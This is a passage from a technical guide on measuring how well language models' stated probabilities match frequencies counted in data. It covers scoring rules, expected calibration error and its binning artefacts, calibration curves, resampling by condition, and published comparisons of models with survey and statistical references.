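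Strict propriety means that the true probability gets the best expected score, but it doesn't determine how two wrong forecasts rank. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show this in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* for an event with a probability of 0.001. A forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, but its expected penalty under the logarithmic score is infinite. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a similar example, in which 0 beats 0.25 when the true probability is 0.1, and concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between forecasts.

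Whether an estimate of zero is worse than an overestimate depends on how the estimate is used. If a hospital can expect 100 cases among 1,000 patients, planning for none misses by 100 and planning for 250 misses by 150, so planning for none is better if only the size of the miss matters. Zero is the worse estimate in a diagnostic program that multiplies probabilities, because it rules out a disease no matter what the other symptoms are.

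### Stated zeros

Logarithmic measures require replacing a stated zero with a small number, and the result depends heavily on that number. For a reference frequency of 0.002, Woodrow and Piech's replacement of 0.000001 gives a log-odds error of 7.6, while 0.00005 gives 3.7. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the Brier score because it is hard to justify one adjustment over another.

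The answer format can help the tester choose a value to replace a stated probability of zero. If the model had to answer in whole notes out of 10,000, a zero could mean anything below half a note, so 0.00005 is the most generous replacement. The tester should choose the value before seeing the results and check whether a smaller one changes the ranking of the models.

When the counted frequency f is 0, its log-odds are infinite, so the reference needs smoothing too. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) adds a small constant before comparing the words people use to complete sentences with a model's probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence needs no smoothing when f = 0, because it equals −ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated probability. If the model answers 0.01, the divergence is about 0.01.

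Log-odds also exaggerate the noise in small counts. For a rare target, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly one divided by the square root of the co-occurrence count. With ten co-occurrences, this is 0.32, so chance alone can easily make the odds wrong by a factor of 1.4.

### Weighting by item or by support

Averaging over items gives every pair the same weight, while averaging over notes gives more weight to conditions with more notes. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.02 on a condition with 10,000 notes and by 0.20 on one with 100. The average error is 0.11 over items and 0.022 over notes. The first is the expected error for a randomly chosen pair, and the second is the expected error for the pair that a randomly chosen note belongs to.

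Weighting by support can also make the estimate more precise, because well-supported items have less noise. Mimori and colleagues find that weights proportional to n are the most precise if noise within items is the main source of variation, and that equal weights are best if the items themselves differ more. Testers rarely know in advance which case applies, and Mimori and colleagues use equal weights.

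For most frequency tests, weighting all items equally is safer than weighting them by support, which would hide errors on rare conditions. Correcting for the noise floor removes the bias caused by low support, but the estimates for items with low support still scatter widely. If the tester sampled some strata more heavily than others, the sampling weights must be applied as well, whichever weighting is used.

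### Resampling whole conditions

The average error needs an interval of its own, which the tester can get by resampling whole conditions:

1. Draw conditions at random with replacement, as many as there are in the test, and take all the items of each condition drawn.
2. Compute the average corrected error. If a condition came up twice, count its items twice.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

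*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas with 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six, shows the effect on real data. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11 to 27 per cent wider than resampling single comparisons did, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) tested this kind of resampling in simulations with several texts per person. Resampling people and then texts within each person was more accurate when people had a moderate number of texts, but too cautious when they had only a few. For intervals calculated from a formula, Anglin recommends adjusting the degrees of freedom as well as the effective sample size. With 25 conditions, this means multiplying the standard error by 2.06 instead of 1.96. Leaving out one condition at a time is another simple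 check. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this with their 15 survey waves, and no main result moved by more than 0.2 percentage points.

To compare two models on the same items, the tester should resample the differences between the models' errors. Ten models give 45 such comparisons, and about two would appear significant at the 5 per cent level even if all the models were equally good. The *evalci* library therefore adjusts for all the comparisons at once, including any the tester did not plan to report.

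## Bins, calibration curves and their artefacts

Mean absolute error and similar measures score each item separately, so they don't show whether the items a model puts at 0.40 have reference frequencies that average 0.40. To check this, the tester has to group items with similar answers and compare each group's mean answer with its mean reference frequency. The result depends on how the tester forms the groups, sometimes so much that the same answers look too extreme in one plot and too cautious in another.

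### Expected calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the items into bins by stated probability and computes

ECE = Σ (N_b/N) |q̄_b − f̄_b|,

where N is the number of items, N_b the number in bin b, and q̄_b and f̄_b the mean stated probability and mean reference frequency in that bin. Here are eight invented items:

| Stated probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
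|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference frequency | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With four bins of equal width, the calculation is:

| Bin | Items | Mean stated probability | Mean reference frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 4 | 0.0925 | 0.0900 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 2 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
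| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The ECE is (4 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.175 + 0.10 + 0.20)/8 = 0.083, while the mean absolute error is 0.113. The ECE is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin.

Some of this cancellation follows from the definition of calibration. The two items at 0.15 are the earlier pair, with an ECE of zero and a mean absolute error of 0.10. No choice of bins can separate them, because the model gave both the same answer. The answers of 0.02 and 0.05, one too low and the other too high, cancel only because the bin is wide enough to hold both. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, for any set of bins, this second kind of cancellation can make the binned error zero even when the true calibration error is at least 0.49.

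A model can therefore have a low ECE and still give poor answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with prices on a prediction market for 1,367 real events. Llama 4 Scout had a lower ECE than the market (0.060 against 0.069) but a clearly worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). Testers should report a measure of item-level error alongside the ECE, because neither can be calculated from the other.

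### Choosing the bins

Splitting a bin can raise the ECE but never lower it, since errors that cancelled in one bin may not cancel in two. With a single bin, the ECE is just the difference between the overall means. With one item per bin, it is the mean absolute error. Everything else lies between these limits, as the eight items show:

| Grouping | Score |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.058 |
| Four bins of two items each | 0.058 |
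| Four bins of equal width | 0.083 |
| One bin per distinct answer | 0.088 |
| One bin per item (mean absolute error) | 0.113 |

Kumar and colleagues saw the effect in an image classifier. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice that.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) report in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* that the most popular choice is 15 bins of equal width. This works badly for a frequency test if most of the answers are small. The lowest bin would run from 0 to 0.067 and might contain most of the items, while several of the upper bins would hold one or two each. Bins with equal numbers of items avoid nearly empty bins, and Roelofs and colleagues found that such bins gave more accurate estimates for every binned measure they tried. But the top bin may then have to stretch from, say,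 0.3 to 0.95 to collect enough items.

Logarithmic bins, like logarithmic strata, show errors on rare pairs best. They improve the plot but not the ECE, which still measures absolute gaps, so errors on small probabilities barely change it. The tester can fix this by comparing the log-odds of the two means in each bin instead of subtracting the means.

Language models often answer in round numbers. If a model uses only a dozen different answers, each can have its own bin, so there are no bin edges to choose. Edges matter most when nearly every answer is different. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Plots of the same forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins look drastically different, and the 10-bin plot has a sharp spike near 0.25 with no obvious meaning.

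Some plots put each point at the centre of its bin, which can mislead when the answers are bunched at one end. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing it at the bin's mean stated probability instead. This is essential for logarithmic bins, because the centre of the bin from 0.01 to 0.1 is 0.055, while most of the answers in it may be near 0.02.

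### Why the ECE comes out too high

The ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance differences add up across bins instead of cancelling. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 500 independent items, but its answers scatter around the reference frequencies with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average absolute gap in a bin of m items is then about 0.08/√m. The ECE is therefore about 0.011 with ten bins of 50 items and 0.025 with fifty bins of 10, although the true value is zero.

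Scoring against single notes would add more noise than scoring against frequencies. At a frequency of 0.15, yes-or-no outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.36, and ten bins would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of 0.040. Most calibration research uses such outcomes and therefore needs large samples. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that detecting a calibration error of 2 per cent takes over 10,000 outcomes, and that with fewer than 500 the error must exceed 10 per cent to be detectable. A frequency test needs fewer items because each reference frequency is an average over many notes.

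Too few bins hide real errors, and too many add noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper limit on the total bias and finds that the number of bins that minimises this limit grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many items justify only twice as many bins. Roelofs and colleagues propose a practical method for choosing the number. The tester starts with two equal-count bins, adds more until the mean outcome no longer rises from each bin to the next, and then uses the last number for which it did. For ten image classifiers, they compared which of three recalibration methods would be selected using their measure and using the standard ECE. The selection agreed with their best estimate of the truth in seven cases with their measure and in three with the standard ECE.

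The tester can also subtract the expected noise, as with item-level errors, provided the gaps are squared. For a bin of m items the corrected value is

(q̄_b − f̄_b)² − s²/m,

where s² is the sample variance of the differences q − f in the bin. With ten items, a mean gap of 0.04 and s = 0.10, this is 0.0016 − 0.0010 = 0.0006, so the gap shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.024. Kumar and colleagues use the equivalent correction for yes-or-no outcomes, which they take from meteorology. They prove that the number of outcomes needed for a given accuracy then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of the number itself. Items that share a condition are not independent, and for them s²/m is too small. The tester can replace it with the variance of the mean gap when whole conditions are resampled.

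### Curves without fixed bins

A calibration curve gives the mean reference frequency for each stated probability. Binning estimates this curve with flat steps whose edges the tester chooses. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead determine the edges from the data with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls and which Woodrow and Piech used for recalibration. The algorithm goes through the items in order of stated probability and averages neighbouring reference frequencies whenever they drop.

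In the eight items, the first two references fall from 0.04 to 0.02, so both become 0.03. The two items at 0.15 share an answer, so both get the mean of their references, 0.15. The next two fall from 0.20 to 0.15 and become 0.175, and the last two fall from 0.70 to 0.60 and become 0.65. The resulting curve never falls, so the algorithm stops. It has formed four bins of two items without being given any edges. Dimitriadis and colleagues worked with yes-or-no events, but *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the method to other numerical outcomes, including frequencies.

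Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a confidence band around the estimated curve to show where the true curve may lie, and a consistency band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated model's curve could stray by chance. For yes-or-no events, the tester gets a consistency band by simulating outcomes as if each stated probability were correct. In a frequency test, simulating each item's count this way makes the band too narrow, because it assumes that the model is right about every item, which is a much stronger assumption than calibration. A confidence band made by resampling whole conditions doesn't have this problem.

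Kernel smoothing replaces the steps with a moving average. The height of the curve at a stated probability t is

Σ K(qᵢ − t) fᵢ / Σ K(qᵢ − t),

where the weight K shrinks as an item's answer gets further from t. The width of the kernel now matters in the way the number of bins did before. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and found that the smoothed curve mostly agreed with the binned plot. In a frequency test that width would blur together everything below 0.1, so it is better to smooth on the log-odds scale. Błasiok and Nakkiran developed a version that picks the width automatically. But smoothing is no guarantee of accuracy, and an earlier kernel method was by far the most biased of the estimators that Roelofs and colleagues tried on realistic data, though the least biased for perfectly calibrated models.

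A smooth curve close to the diagonal also does not show how well the answers separate frequent pairs from rare ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods from smoothed plots, and added a measure of that separation to the plot.

### Calibration error as the gain from recalibration

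Recalibrating a miscalibrated model can make its errors smaller. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, build on this to measure calibration error as the improvement that the best possible recalibration would bring. For squared errors, it is the average of

(q − f)² − (g(q) − f)²,

where g(q) is the recalibrated answer. With the isotonic curve for the eight items, the mean squared error falls from 0.0180 to 0.0033, a gain of 0.0147.

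This gain is too large because the same items supplied the curve and the score. Berta and colleagues avoid that by cross-validation. Adapted to a frequency test, the procedure is:

1. Divide the conditions into five groups and set one aside.
2. Fit a recalibration curve to the items of the other four.
3. Compute the gain on the items of the group set aside.
4. Do the same for each group in turn and average the five gains.

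An imperfect curve can't reduce squared error more than the best one, so this estimate is on average no higher than the true calibration error, whereas the usual ECE tends to be too high. The estimate needs no correction for the noise floor, because the noise in f adds the same amount to both squared errors and cancels when they are subtracted.

Berta and colleagues' main contribution is a version for absolute gaps, which the ECE uses. An item scores q − f if the curve lies below the model's answer and f − q if it lies above. For example, if the curve lies below an answer of 0.30, an item with a reference of 0.20 scores 0.10, and one with a reference of 0.35 scores −0.05. Because scores can be negative, chance differences can cancel. The curve only has to be on the correct side of the answer, which is much easier than getting its height right.

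The method was tested on the predictions of 176 real classifiers, with new yes-or-no outcomes drawn from known probabilities so that the true calibration error was known. For absolute gaps, most estimators that used the same data for fitting and scoring were too high in 69 to 98 per cent of the draws, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for the cross-validated versions. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84 per cent of the true value for absolute gaps but only 37 per cent for squared ones, so the absolute version is the better choice.

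However, the gain over a simple method was modest. A plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as V-ECE on absolute gaps, and estimators without cross-validation were better at ranking models by those gaps. A tester with one or two thousand items can reasonably use equal-count bins and add the cross-validated figure to check that the error is real.

### A line in log-odds

A straight line on the log-odds scale is a simpler calibration curve, with only two numbers to estimate:

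ln(f/(1 − f)) = β + α ln(q/(1 − q)).

A calibrated model has α = 1 and β = 0. If α is 1 and β is −0.69, the correct odds are half the stated odds at every level. An α below 1 means the answers are too spread out, and an α above 1 means they are too close together.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) fitted this line to the judgments of 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Their average α was about 0.29. With β near zero, a stated 0.90 corresponded to a true frequency of about 0.65. One group then practised with an AI system that showed cautious probabilities. In a later test without the system, their α was 0.55, so a stated 0.90 corresponded to a true frequency of about 0.77.

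In that experiment half the cells were cancerous, so it was natural to measure how extreme an answer was by its distance from 0.5. In a corpus most pairs are rare, and the line may cross the diagonal somewhere else. With α = 0.8 and β = −0.44, it crosses at 0.10. Answers below 0.10 are then too low and answers above it are too high, including moderate ones such as 0.30. A tester who reports α and β should also give the crossing point.

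Logistic regression can fit the line directly to the counts, such as 60 notes with B and 340 without. It works with a count of zero, but a stated probability of zero still needs a replacement. It gives more weight to items with more support. Its standard errors assume independent notes, so the tester should again resample whole conditions. A straight line can miss a bend, for instance if a model's stated probabilities are accurate up to 0.3 and far too high beyond that. Plotting the isotonic curve over the line will show the bend.

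### Grouping by answer or by reference

All the curves so far group items by the model's answer and plot the average reference frequency in each group. A tester could just as well group items by reference frequency and average the model's answers. The two plots can suggest opposite faults, even when the model's only fault is random error.

In psychology, studies that averaged people's judgments at each objective probability found people too cautious, while studies that averaged outcomes at each stated probability found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data. It also reproduced the pattern with a model in which random error changes people's true judgments before they answer.

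Suppose a model must choose among five ordered answers for each of 640 items. It picks the right answer half the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to go one step too low or one step too high. An error that would go past either end of the scale leaves the answer at that end.

| Reference frequency | Answer 0.1 | Answer 0.3 | Answer 0.5 | Answer 0.7 | Answer 0.9 | Items | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
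| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 240 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 0.85 |
| Items | 70 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 70 | 640 | |
| Mean reference | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.79 | | |

The last column groups the items by reference frequency. The model looks accurate in the middle and slightly too cautious at the ends, where items with a frequency of 0.9 get a mean answer of 0.85. The bottom row groups the same items by answer, and there the model looks too extreme, because the items it answers with 0.9 have a mean frequency of 0.79.

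The bottom row comes out this way because there are more items in the middle than at the ends. Of the 70 items that the model answered with 0.9, 30 have a counted frequency of 0.9, and 40 have a frequency of 0.7 that the model overestimated. Far fewer items with a frequency of 0.9 got an answer of 0.7, since there were only 40 items with that frequency.

The bottom row therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the model. If each reference frequency had the same number of items, the mean frequency would be 0.85 for answers of 0.9 and 0.70 for answers of 0.7, even though the model would make the same kind of errors. The last column would stay the same. A test with evenly filled strata can produce such a mix, so the plot by answer needs the sampling weights.

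Someone who wants to know what frequency to expect after an answer of 0.9 needs the plot by answer. For that person the overestimate is real, whatever its cause, and replacing each answer with its mean reference lowers the mean squared error in the example from 0.019 to 0.014. The plot by reference is for checking whether the model systematically distorts frequencies, for instance by pulling them towards the middle.

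Grouping items by reference also selects them for their chance errors when support is low, as sorting them into strata does. The tester should again group the items by their frequency in the selection half of the corpus and plot their frequency in the scoring half. Grouping by answer doesn't have this problem, because chance errors in the references average out within each group.

Asking each question several times can help separate random error from a systematic fault. If averaging the answers brings the plot by answer closer to the diagonal, some of the apparent extremity came from random error. If it doesn't, random error may still be the cause, because errors that recur each time a question is asked can still vary unpredictably from item to item. Averaging can't remove these errors, and they have the same effect on the plot as fresh noise. In Woodrow and Piech's word experiment, most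 of the model's error on an item recurred each time.

The word "overconfidence" adds to the confusion. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attributed overconfidence to random error seemed to use the term for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting the numbers, for example that items for which the model answered 0.9 had a mean frequency of 0.79.

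### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a model's calibration:

- A plot of mean reference frequency by stated probability, with sampling weights and with each point at the mean answer of its bin. If many items are rare, both axes should use log-odds.
- A plot of mean answer by reference frequency, grouped on one half of the corpus and plotted with the other.
- The number of items behind each point and an interval from resampling whole conditions. A gap of 0.20 in a bin with one item, like the last bin in the first example, means very little.
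- The ECE with its number and type of bins, and a measure without bins, such as the cross-validated gain.
- The mean absolute error over the items.

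## What tests against counted data have found

Published tests seem to contradict each other. Nafar and Venable conclude that language models give meaningful probabilities for real-world events, while Plečko and colleagues conclude that models perform poorly and lack robust knowledge of such distributions. Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Suppose a model doubles every frequency (the figures are invented):

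| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference frequency | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model's answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The model's stated probabilities put the items in the right order, so it gets a perfect score when only the ranking is tested. Its mean absolute error is 0.19, which is much better than the 0.31 from always answering 0.5 but worse than the 0.11 from always answering the mean reference frequency. All three results are correct, but testers who each report only one of them will disagree about whether the model's probabilities are informative.

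The studies below took their reference values mainly from surveys, records and published statistical models rather than counts in text. Most of them tested language models that are now out of date.

### Good ranking, poor calibration

In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models on the answers of 160,000 people to a US census survey. Given ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, each model estimated the probability that the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers obtained each estimate both from token probabilities and by asking for a number. The table shows four of the instruction-tuned models and two conventional programs trained on the answers of 1.5 million other people in the survey. The ranking score is the chance that a person who earned more than $50,000 gets a higher estimate than one who earned less, and guessing would score 0.50.

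| | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated number | Ranking, token probability | Ranking, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

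When measured by token probabilities, all four language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their calibration errors were at least seven times as large. Asking for a number instead reduced the calibration error of most tuned models but made their rankings slightly worse. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five survey questions in the study, but which model varied by question. A good result on income is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be calibrated on other questions.

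Some later studies judge models mainly by how well they rank cases. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on four prediction tasks, with 300 records for each. When they asked Gemini for a probability ten times and averaged the answers, its ranking scores were 0.86 for income, 0.82 for heart disease, 0.84 for stroke and 0.53 for loan default. So Gemini could tell likely stroke patients from unlikely ones, but was hardly better than chance at spotting bad loans.

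The paper's own method, PRISM, builds its estimate one fact at a time. It asks the model for the risk with and without a given fact, such as an age of 79, and takes the difference in log-odds. It averages this difference over ten random selections of the person's other facts, then adds the averages for all the facts to a starting value. PRISM raised Gemini's score on the loan dataset to 0.65. On the other three datasets it changed the score by 0.03 or less, about the size of the standard error.

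The ranking scores do not measure whether the probabilities are right. Half of the 300 records in each set were positive cases by design, and changing PRISM's starting value changes the probabilities without affecting the ranking. For one 82-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and heart disease, the contributions to her stroke risk add up to 4.24 in log-odds. The researchers started from a risk of 1 per cent (−4.60 in log-odds) and arrived at 41 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent would have given 89 per cent. The researchers also report that PRISM's probabilities are well calibrated if the starting value is well chosen.

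### Clinicians, guesses and base rates

When a test scores absolute values, the result depends on the baseline. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison with people in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*. They gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered in a survey, and ran each case 100 times. The table gives the median answers, in per cent, for the four cases that described a patient.

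| Case | Reference before test | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Reference after positive test | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 72 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 1 | 5 | 3–9 | 8 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4 | 3 | 10 | 2–11 | 69 | 70 |
| Bacteria in urine without symptoms | 0–1 | 26 | 20 | 0–8 | 90 | 80 |

Before the test result was given, GPT-4 had a smaller mean error than the clinicians in all four cases. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was accurate, since in one case both gave answers of 20 per cent or more when the true probability was at most 1 per cent. GPT-4's median in that case was further from the truth than the clinicians', but its mean error was smaller (26 points against 32) because its answers were close together, while some clinicians gave very high ones. The fifth case supplied the necessary statistics, so it tested calculation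 and not knowledge of disease. GPT-4 correctly answered 2 per cent, while the clinicians' median was 95 per cent.

Nafar and Venable used guessing as their baseline. Each of their eighty networks has tables of the probability of each state of a variable, given the states of the variables that influence it. They had the model fill in these tables in two ways. In one, they asked about each state separately and rescaled the answers to add up to one, so that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 would become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. In the other, they asked for the full distribution at once. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the whole network with the model's numbers and the published network.

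Asking about each state separately worked better for seven of the eight models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3. The researchers suggest that when a model writes several numbers in a row, the early ones bias the later ones. Both methods beat a uniform distribution for all the models without special training in reasoning, though not always by a statistically clear margin. Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, probably because tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, and this measure heavily penalises giving a near-zero probability to something that happens.

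The networks are an imperfect reference. Their tables come from academic papers, and some may be expert judgements rather than counts. The networks are also public, so the language models may have been trained on them.

Plečko and colleagues also found that models beat a uniform guess, but they judged the result much more harshly. They set 75 tasks with one condition, such as marijuana use by age, and 94 harder tasks with two to five conditions. On their scale, uniform guessing scores 0, and 100 means the model's error is no larger than the survey's sampling error. The best open models averaged 41 on the simpler tasks and 33 on the harder ones when asked for a probability directly, but only 22 and 17 when the researchers used token probabilities. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on the 63 harder tasks they were given, but they did not clearly beat the base rate predictor, which scored 46.

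Models did best on arrests, census questions, university degrees and occupations. They did worse on the datasets about health, drug use, household finances and political views. Further training on samples from the same datasets helped little.

The two results are compatible. A model that gives each outcome roughly its overall frequency, whatever the conditions, will beat a uniform guess. Nafar and Venable did not include a base rate predictor, so their comparison can't show whether the models' probabilities also reflected the effect of the conditions.

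### Knowing how one thing changes another

Correlations test more directly whether a model knows how two things are related, because someone who knows only how common each one is can do no better than answer zero. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o for the correlation between 2,096 pairs of variables from real datasets. Nearly all the pairs came from ten equal-width bins of correlation between −1 and 1, with 200 pairs in each.

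GPT-4o got the sign right for 78.8 per cent of the pairs, with a mean absolute error of 0.26. Always answering zero would give an error of about 0.5 on a set spread this evenly. The results varied over the ten bins:

- For strongly negative correlations the estimates were too high, and for strongly positive ones they were too low. Both errors move the estimate towards zero.
- The sign was almost always right for correlations beyond ±0.7. It was wrong most often for weak correlations, especially around −0.15.
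- The model's distributions gave the least weight to the true value for moderately negative correlations, around −0.5.

The bins are based on the true correlation, so this pattern is not an artefact of grouping by answer. It may still be sensible behaviour, since answering closer to zero reduces a model's expected error when it is uncertain about a pair.

GPT-4o's answers therefore reflected some information about how variables are related, though a comparison with base rates alone might lead a reader to doubt this. But the test set favours the model, because the researchers kept only statistically significant correlations, and strong correlations are far more common in the set than among random pairs of variables. A frequency test also requires more than the sign of a correlation. For two conditions in the archive, we can tell from the sign whether B is more common with A than without it,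 but not whether P(B|A) is 0.10 or 0.40.

Gong and Castro Fernandez got useful results from token probabilities, which did badly in the eighty networks. Nafar and Venable had used the probability of a word such as "True". Gong and Castro Fernandez instead asked the model for a number and used the probabilities of the different numbers it might write. They then widened this distribution by an amount chosen using 300 other pairs of variables. The resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true correlation 89 per cent of the time. When they asked GPT-4o to state a mean and a standard deviation, the intervals contained it 49 per cent of the time. The model gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for about three-quarters of the pairs, whatever the variables were.

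To check whether GPT-4o was only recalling known correlations, the researchers took 84 pairs whose correlation it had given the right sign and had another model invent circumstances that would reverse the relationship. GPT-4o switched to the new sign in 95 per cent of cases.

### Accuracy in equivalent samples

An error can also be expressed as the number of real notes that would give an equally accurate estimate. A frequency counted in n notes has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, the noise floor from earlier. Setting this equal to the model's squared error gives

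n = p(1 − p)/(q − p)².

If the true probability in the archive is 0.15, the model's answer of 0.40 is about as accurate as an estimate from a random sample of two notes (0.1275/0.0625). An answer of 0.20 would be as accurate as an estimate from 51 notes. For a set of items, the tester averages the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. By this measure, the model that doubles every frequency is about as accurate as an estimate from 2.5 notes per item.

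The measure can make inaccurate answers about rare events look better than they are. If the true frequency is 0.002, an answer of 0.01 is five times too high but still rates as equal to an estimate from 31 notes, because 31 notes are nearly useless for estimating something so rare.

Renda and colleagues report that a model's estimate is about as accurate as one calculated from five records. Their 178 statistics comprise 43 on job postings from Glassdoor, 61 on company finances from PitchBook and 74 from an American health survey. They kept only those of the randomly defined groups described earlier that were large enough and whose average differed from the overall average by at least 5 per cent and by more than the standard error of the group's average.

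The tests covered GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B, and excluded a smaller Llama model that confused the units. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from a few random records of the same group.

| Records | Job postings | Company finances | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
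| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

A rate of 50 per cent means that the model and the records are about equally good. o4-mini was about as good as fewer than five records on job postings and between ten and twenty on health. On company finances it won about half the time against any number of records, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes an average over thirty companies not much more reliable than one over five. "About five" is therefore a rough summary of results that varied widely by subject.

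Win rates also don't measure the size of the misses. By average error, most of the models were no better than five records and some were significantly worse, so some of their misses must have been large.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines the equivalent sample size differently, as the smallest amount of data from which a chosen algorithm learns to predict as accurately as the model. The size is infinite if the algorithm never matches the model's accuracy, and choosing a poor algorithm makes the model look better.

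*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested estimates of the share of a benchmark's questions that an AI system answers correctly. On 71 cases, Anthropic's model Opus had a root-mean-square error of 0.136, compared with 0.217 for always answering 0.5. Its estimate was as accurate as an estimate based on about eight of the system's own answers.

### Model estimates as pseudo-counts

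An estimate worth only a few notes can still help someone who has only a few notes. Nafar and Venable combine the two by treating the model's answer as imaginary observations, or pseudo-counts. With x co-occurrences in n notes and a stated probability q, the combined estimate is

(αq + x)/(α + n),

where α is the number of imaginary notes. This is the beta-binomial estimate from earlier, with the model's answer in place of the base rate. Suppose the tester has found B in 3 of 20 notes and the model answers 0.40. With α = 10 the combined estimate is 7/30 = 0.23, and with α = 2 it is 3.8/22 = 0.17.

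The best value of α follows from the expected squared error,

[α²(q − p)² + np(1 − p)]/(α + n)².

The expected squared error is lowest when α = p(1 − p)/(q − p)², which is the equivalent sample size, so a model worth two notes should be weighted as two notes. The error is then p(1 − p)/(α + n), the same as if the tester had found α more real notes.

The weight α doesn't have to be exact, because adding the model's answer improves on the data alone, for any n, as long as α is at most twice the equivalent sample size. In the archive, a weight of up to four notes helps on average, but a weight of ten raises the typical error with 20 notes from 0.080 to 0.099. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives the corresponding rule for regression.

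Nafar and Venable tested pseudo-counts by drawing cases at random from their networks. GPT-4o's estimates combined with three cases came closer to the published tables than either the estimates alone or the raw frequencies from 30 cases. Raw frequencies are a weak baseline because many rows of the tables get no data, so pseudo-counts from a uniform distribution are a fairer comparison. Pseudo-counts from GPT-4o's estimates did better than these too, most clearly with 3 to 30 cases. With 10,000 cases, the data alone did best.

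Adding GPT-4o's estimates also helped networks classify cases, such as patients with and without heart disease. On nine datasets, with only ten training cases, the estimates raised the average F1 score from 0.63 to 0.70 for one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for a simpler type. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct.) With all the training data, the improvement was not statistically significant.

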